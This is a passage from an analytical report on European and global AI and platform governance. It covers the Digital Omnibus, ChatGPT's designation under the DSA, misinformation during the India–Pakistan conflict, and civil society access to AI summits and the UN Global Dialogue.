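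The argument for delaying parts of the AI Act is better. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the conservative German legislator Axel Voss, told Jahangir in *Addressing Questions Over Europe's AI Act, Digital Sovereignty, and More* (2025) that national authorities, technical standards and the Commission's AI office would not be ready in time. He supported a short, targeted delay but opposed reopening the act. Robin Berjon, a technologist whom Jahangir had quoted as a severe critic of the Omnibus, acknowledged in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (September 2026) that a few of the data provisions genuinely simplified the rules, but found that a larger number would work against the Commission's own aims.

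The data half of the package is still not law. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, which makes data harder to link to a person. The critics have therefore won one of their main points, at least among governments, but they have done worse on AI training, which the Council wants to make easier. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that campaigners call this a blanket permission, and that the camps in the European Parliament were still far apart. The Council and Parliament must now agree on a text. The October position does not cover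 the AI Act, whose amendments are in a separate proposal.

### The effect of a European retreat

Jahangir wrote that the GDPR had influenced laws from Brazil to India and California, and that a reversal in Brussels could change how governments worldwide approach privacy and AI. McGruer, an American industry lobbyist, raised a related worry in *Privacy, AI and the need for a coherent global baseline*, asking what would happen to countries that had worked hard to emulate the GDPR if Europe then changed it.

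Neither shows that another country plans to follow. Brazil's privacy law would stay in force even if Europe amended its own, and Jahangir's article quotes no official or campaigner working in Brazil or India. A European amendment is more likely to affect other countries through companies and through legislatures still drafting laws. Companies that have applied European standards everywhere might stop, and local lobbyists could tell legislators that even Europe had found its rules too strict. Looser European law might also give other governments room to write rules that suit them better, a possibility that Jahangir's article leaves out.

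Jahangir returned to Europe's influence abroad in interviews that year, asking Zenner what signal even a limited delay to the AI Act would send globally. Zenner answered that, without clear communication, other countries might conclude that the EU no longer believed in its own framework. In July, Jahangir joined Fawaz Shaheen and Shashank Mohan, hosts of the Centre for Communication Governance's Delhi podcast, to discuss how geopolitics drives technology policy.

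In November, Jahangir interviewed Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute and Julia Smakman of the Ada Lovelace Institute for the Tech Policy Press episode *What Is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push?* (2025). Both institutes research AI's effects on society. European leaders were then calling for digital sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. The episode centred on what kind of sovereignty they were building if the Omnibus tilted power toward large technology firms. The question is fair, but it starts from the critics' reading of the Omnibus.

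### ChatGPT under the DSA

While the Commission was loosening some rules, it was also deciding whether to apply the DSA to an AI chatbot for the first time. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. That was far above the threshold for the DSA's strictest duties, but those duties apply only to online platforms and search engines. Jahangir (2025) explained in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* that this left ChatGPT's status unclear, because it can search the web but also writes its own answers, and legislators drafted the DSA for services that carry, store or find other people's content.

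Joan Barata, a law professor in Porto, told Jahangir that only some of ChatGPT's features could strictly count as search, and warned of overlaps between the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act. Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam saw advantages in using both laws. The DSA gives researchers a right to access data, which the AI Act does not, and Helberger thought this right might extend to training data or model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior.

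The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine at the end of August 2026. By then, OpenAI was reporting about 159.1 million users of the search feature, according to Search Engine Journal. The Commission dealt with the difficulty of classifying ChatGPT by calling it a "hybrid service", according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. Stan adds that the platform label would have brought protection from liability. The DSA generally shields companies that host other people's content until they know it is illegal, but that protection is a poor fit for a chatbot's own answers.

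OpenAI's new duties begin in January 2027. It must assess how the service could affect fundamental rights, elections, minors and mental health, and act on the risks it finds. Vermeulen notes in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it must also publish a register of its advertisements. Limiting the designation to ChatGPT's search feature could weaken these duties, since someone who confides in ChatGPT about depression may never use that feature.

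The duties concern risks within the EU, so OpenAI does not have to assess how ChatGPT affects elections in Pakistan, where parties told Jahangir they had used it to write campaign material. Pakistani users might still benefit if OpenAI made a safety change to the model everywhere, which is often cheaper than keeping separate versions, but it could make the change only in Europe. Laureline Lemoine of the consultancy AWO told Jahangir that compliance might slow the release of new features there, so European users may get a different product anyway.

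### Platforms in the India–Pakistan conflict

*Between Borders and Lies* (2025) is the most detailed account in Jahangir's work of platforms failing users outside the West. During the May 2025 conflict, Jahangir hosted this podcast episode with Pratik Sinha, co-founder of the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, and Asad Baig of Media Matters for Democracy.

Alt News normally published two or three fact-checks a day, but during the conflict it published between 11 and 15 a day. Sinha said that false claims came mainly from Pakistan on the first day and increasingly from India after that. Most of the material was old footage from Gaza, Lebanon or Sudan, or clips from a military video game. Sinha had seen only two or three AI-generated videos, two of which imitated the Pakistani military's spokesman. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025), however, reports that "numerous" AI-generated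 videos circulated, and describes a video in which the spokesman falsely appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Sinha's number is one fact-checker's observation, so it doesn't establish how many there were.

Baig thought the most common kind of false report in Pakistan came from television news and was then shared online. Sinha agreed that mainstream media had played a huge part in India. Nabiya Khan (2025) likewise found in *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink* that both newsrooms and platforms had spread the propaganda. Rules for platforms alone would therefore have missed an important source of false information.

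Baig nevertheless put most of the blame on distribution. He estimated that a fact-check reached only 1 or 2 per cent as many people as the falsehood it corrected, and inferred that the platforms' algorithms were amplifying the conflict. The figure came from an unfinished study by his organisation. The gap could also arise because corrections appear later and people prefer to share dramatic news. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know what each platform's algorithm recommended and to whom. The DSA lets approved researchers request such data to study risks in the EU, but Baig had no comparable right to data about Pakistan.

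The guests disagreed about whether the situation had worsened since the last major crisis in 2019. Sinha saw mostly the same kinds of falsehood, over a longer period. Baig thought the situation was much worse because support for fact-checking had collapsed. He said Meta had withdrawn its funding and the United States had ended roughly 500 projects in Pakistan, about a quarter of them on disinformation. Media Matters for Democracy lost five projects, including a fact-checking tool that served 14 newsrooms. Sinha, whose site is funded by donations and had never taken Meta's money, believed that other Indian fact-checkers were still receiving it. The American cuts therefore support Baig's argument better than the claim of a general withdrawal by Meta does.

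When Jahangir asked about censorship, both guests accused platforms of a double standard, saying they cited free expression when fact-checkers asked them to act against falsehoods but abandoned it when a powerful government made demands. Sinha said that X had recently withheld about 8,000 Indian accounts, including those of senior journalists, because companies would not risk losing the Indian market. He also wanted platforms to remove people who had spread disinformation for years. This is compatible with his objection to government censorship only if someone independent decides who the repeat offenders are, since a government could easily include its critics.

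An Indian version of the DSA would have given journalists a right to an explanation and an appeal, and might have allowed researchers to test Baig's claim about algorithms. It would have done much less about the withheld accounts if the government's orders were lawful in India, because platforms are also expected to respect lawful orders under the DSA.

Baig did not want governments to regulate platforms at all, because he expected them to use the power politically. Sinha's co-founder at Alt News, Mohammed Zubair, had spent 23 days in jail in 2022. Baig instead proposed a civil society coalition to put pressure on the companies. It could publish evidence, but it could not fine anyone or make a company release data. The American cuts had also just taken away much of the money that Pakistani groups would need to run it.

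## Who is heard at AI summits and the United Nations

Jahangir appears to have published nothing devoted to the AI summits or the UN's new AI bodies. Their closest work is the July 2025 podcast on geopolitics with the Centre for Communication Governance. Other writers, speaking for themselves, have debated these meetings in Tech Policy Press and in the publications of GNI, Jahangir's former employer.

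Some think the meetings have let more people in and put development higher on the agenda. Others agree that more people attend but doubt that the newcomers influence any decisions. The harshest critics think the summits are mostly for show.

### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the fourth AI summit in February 2026, after the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. It was the first in the Global South. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) reports that more than 100 countries took part and describes a shift since 2023 from narrow safety strategies to inclusion, equity and development. The summit's declaration supports this, since only one of its seven themes is security and trust. The others include skills, scientific research and access to computing resources. In Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India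 summit*, Namya Mahajan, co-founder of the Indian education nonprofit Rocket Learning, called the choice of India a step forward.

Access was also wider than before. After the 2025 Paris summit, Access Now complained in *AI Action Summit* that the organisers had invited only a few civil society groups, especially from the Global Majority. India opened its summit to the public, set up working groups beforehand and accredited events run by civil society. The Indian group IT for Change took part in three of the working groups' consultations.

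Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge these gains in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, an article in Tech Policy Press. The four work for GNI and the Centre for Communication Governance. They argue that civil society could speak at the summit but had little say over its agenda or results. India decided how far to include these groups, and they had no chance to negotiate the terms. Civil society could not attend on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives.

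Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, made the same complaint, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*. Security might explain a shorter guest list that day, but not why it included executives and left out civil society.

Hickok and colleagues blame much of this on how the summits are organised. The summits have no secretariat and no open process for choosing hosts. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only in New Delhi, which makes it hard for a small organisation to plan or raise money in time. There is no standard procedure for collecting outside contributions, and nobody checks whether governments have kept the promises they made at the last summit.

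Lillian Nalwoga of CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, makes a similar case about governments. Nalwoga writes in *India AI Impact Summit* that only two African heads of state, from Mauritius and Seychelles, came to New Delhi, along with ministers from four other countries, and that 11 African countries endorsed the declaration. The list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 12 of the continent's 54 countries, compared with all 27 members of the European Union. Nigeria, South Africa and Pakistan are not on the list, though Pakistan's relations with India could explain its absence.

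Nalwoga infers that India either consulted African countries too little or chose an agenda that did not suit them. That may be right, but according to the same article, African governments also lack the money to attend such meetings regularly and coordinate poorly with companies and civil society. Those problems could have kept countries away from the summit even if they liked its agenda. Rwanda also co-chaired the working group on human capital, so at least one African government had a role in the preparations.

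### Paying for people to attend

GNI and the Centre for Communication Governance tried to reduce the cost barrier through a joint programme, Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI). They supported 52 civil society leaders, most of them from the Global Majority, to attend the New Delhi summit, according to GNI's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*. Elsewhere, the summary says "four dozen" experts received travel support. MAP-AI also held seven preparatory events, in cities including Buenos Aires, Cape Town and Oslo.

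The programme held a forum in New Delhi on 16 February for about 300 academics and civil society participants, and a public meeting the next day for more than 400 people from over 55 countries. A draft agenda, the Global Network Initiative's *Reinforcements & Learning* (2026), lists an Indian foreign ministry official on a panel with the head of IT for Change, and Amazon and Microsoft staff on other panels. Hickok and colleagues want the summits to mix governments, companies and civil society in this way. But this event was held in a hotel alongside the summit, and governments did not negotiate the declaration there.

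According to GNI, about 31 per cent of participants in the public meeting came from South Asia, 22 per cent from North America, 18 per cent from Africa and 7 per cent from Latin America. More people came from North America than from Africa, even though the organisers wanted to raise the profile of the Global Majority and had paid for some of its experts to travel.

The organisers also have their own interests. Google and Amazon were among the meeting's sponsors, and GNI has a reason to conclude that governments need more meetings like the ones it runs. Nelson made the complaint about Modi's speech independently, so these interests don't undermine it, but they are a reason to be cautious about GNI's claims for its own programme.

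### The summit as display

Apar Gupta, a lawyer and the founding director of India's Internet Freedom Foundation, expected little from the summit. In *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, which Tech Policy Press published the day before the summit opened, Gupta (2026) examined the programme of 793 public events. Government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of them, and multinational companies and industry associations about 35 per cent. Company chiefs had their own round table, but labour leaders and human rights defenders had no comparable event with access to heads of state.

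Gupta argues that the summit's purpose was to present Modi as a global leader, mainly to Indians. The article describes authorities evicting homeless people from the road to the venue and boys painting its railings with their bare hands. Gupta also doubts that a declaration would change anything, citing India's 2023 G20 presidency. During that presidency, the G20 adopted a framework on digital public infrastructure, the shared systems behind services such as digital identity and payments, which included commitments on human rights and transparency. In the same period, India passed a data protection law that lets the government exempt public bodies and has no exception for journalism.

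The G20 example is a better argument than the count of events because it compares what a government signed with what it then did. The count shows who organised the sessions but not who spoke at them, and a quarter of the programme, or nearly 200 events, had other organisers. Gupta was also predicting the outcome, since the summit had not begun.

Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, reached a similar view during the summit. In *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Sinha (2026) called the summit a "grand spectacle" and saw it as the end point of a shift from safety and regulation to innovation that had been clear in Paris. Research ICT Africa describes this shift as a move towards development, while Sinha also sees it as a move away from regulating companies. Both descriptions fit a declaration that promotes the spread of AI and relies on "industry-led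 voluntary measures" for its security.

Civil society might do better to stay away from the summits if they are only for show. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* asks whether the summits distract from national and local campaigns, such as those over data centres, where opponents of the AI industry have more power. MAP-AI's draft agenda lists the institute's co-executive director, Amba Kak, as a speaker, which suggests that the institute did not decide on a boycott. Gupta respects those who took part in good faith but doubts that the summit's design would reward their work.

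### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has a separate process, which began with the Global Digital Compact of 2024. On 26 August 2025, all 193 member states agreed to create two bodies (Rahimi-Midani, 2025, *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*). The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts report each year on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The UN Secretary-General runs an open nomination process, and selection must balance regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an institution.

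The second body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other groups. It takes place every year in Geneva or New York for up to two days and includes the presentation of an annual report, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) named the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, as co-chairs. After the opening ceremony, the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* allotted an hour to the panel's report, two hours to governments and an hour to a plenary with other groups.

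Attendance figures for Geneva vary widely:

| Source | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs, speaking on 8 July | 2,200 | over 100 |
| Figures published with the co-chairs' summary | over 3,000 | 163 |
| The EU's diplomatic service | over 4,200 | over 170 |

The middle row comes from CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, which also counts more than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations. It is probably the best of the three counts, since the co-chairs' own figures were early. The highest count, from EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, may include people who registered but did not attend. By any of these counts, the Dialogue reached a large share of the world's governments.

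Supporters say the UN process gives poorer countries more than a chance to attend. Every government has an equal seat, and developing countries take part "with full standing to shape outcomes", according to IT-Online. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of the research group Digital Futures Lab provide some evidence in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an article for GNI. They report that more than half of the written suggestions before the meeting came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

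Governments had been less open when they designed the process. In eight months of negotiations they invited civil society, academics and companies only twice, for a couple of hours each time, according to Rahimi-Midani. Iran wanted member states to control the choice of experts for the panel, which would have made the panel less independent.

The co-chairs acknowledged gaps in the Dialogue at a MAP-AI meeting in Geneva on 8 July. Tammsaar referred to criticism that the event could not accommodate every member state. López said indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly because of language barriers. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, several civil society organisations reported having no chance to engage, and participants called some consultations "more monologue than dialogue".

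Aneja and Gupta mainly criticize the Dialogue for having no power to turn discussion into obligations. They also think it avoided the question of which companies and governments were responsible for the harms under discussion, and largely left out AI in warfare and domestic surveillance. The United States either stayed away or took little part. A forum without the United States can give other governments more room to speak, but it is less likely to change what the leading AI companies do, since many of them are based there.

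### Requests and results

The main dispute is over whether being present changes the outcome. One way to test this is to compare what Global Majority groups and their allies wanted with the texts that came out of New Delhi and Geneva. Hickok and colleagues wanted human rights at the centre of AI governance, a way to track commitments and a role for civil society in decisions. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress. Participants at MAP-AI's July meeting called for "red lines", uses of AI that every country would prohibit.

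The Geneva column below covers the four areas of agreement that the co-chairs identified, as given in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

| Request | New Delhi declaration | Geneva areas of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Not mentioned | Must be considered throughout the life of an AI system |
| Financing | Supports affordable access, but commits no money | Calls sustained investment essential, but names no sum or payer |
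| Tracking of commitments | None | None |
| Red lines | None | None |
| Civil society role in decisions | Supports "multistakeholder engagement", with no procedure | Supports "multistakeholder engagement", with no procedure |

Both texts adopt the general aims but leave out almost everything that would commit a government or company to act. The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. This supports the view that attendance has not brought influence, although some of the requests date from after New Delhi and so aren't evidence that the summit ignored them.

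The wider UN process is one possible explanation for the reference to human rights in Geneva, but there are two others. First, the General Assembly had already made human rights one of the Dialogue's subjects in 2025, before the consultations began. Second, India needed a text that the United States, China, Russia and Iran would all endorse, whereas the Geneva co-chairs were describing what they had heard and did not need each government's signature. Participants in MAP-AI's meeting had wanted a stronger discussion of human rights in Geneva.

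Some governments may also have got what they wanted in New Delhi. The declaration promises to respect national sovereignty and supports "locally relevant innovation", both of which appeal to countries that depend on foreign technology. A government that censors its critics would also have welcomed its omission of human rights. Global Majority governments can therefore gain influence at a summit without campaigners from their countries gaining any.

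The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that a revised draft was circulating among EU governments by 10 February, six days before the summit opened in New Delhi, and that its first sentence was the same as the final one. Anyone who wanted to change the text needed to reach the negotiators before then, through the working groups or their own government. The 52 people whom MAP-AI supported could still make contacts at the summit and criticise the result in public, but they probably arrived too late to change much of the wording.

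The best evidence that participation made a difference comes from that earlier stage. MAP-AI contributed to two of the expert groups that India set up before the summit, and GNI says this helped shape a voluntary industry commitment on multilingual AI. Under the commitment, organisations and governments will develop data and tests for under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. That could help people whom current systems serve badly. But GNI is describing its own influence, and both India, with its many languages, and companies looking for customers there had reason to want the commitment anyway.

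Organisers could make such claims easier to check by publishing successive drafts with the contributions they received and their reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Participants at MAP-AI's July meeting similarly asked the UN to clarify how it uses contributions. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, and Switzerland will host the next AI summit that year.
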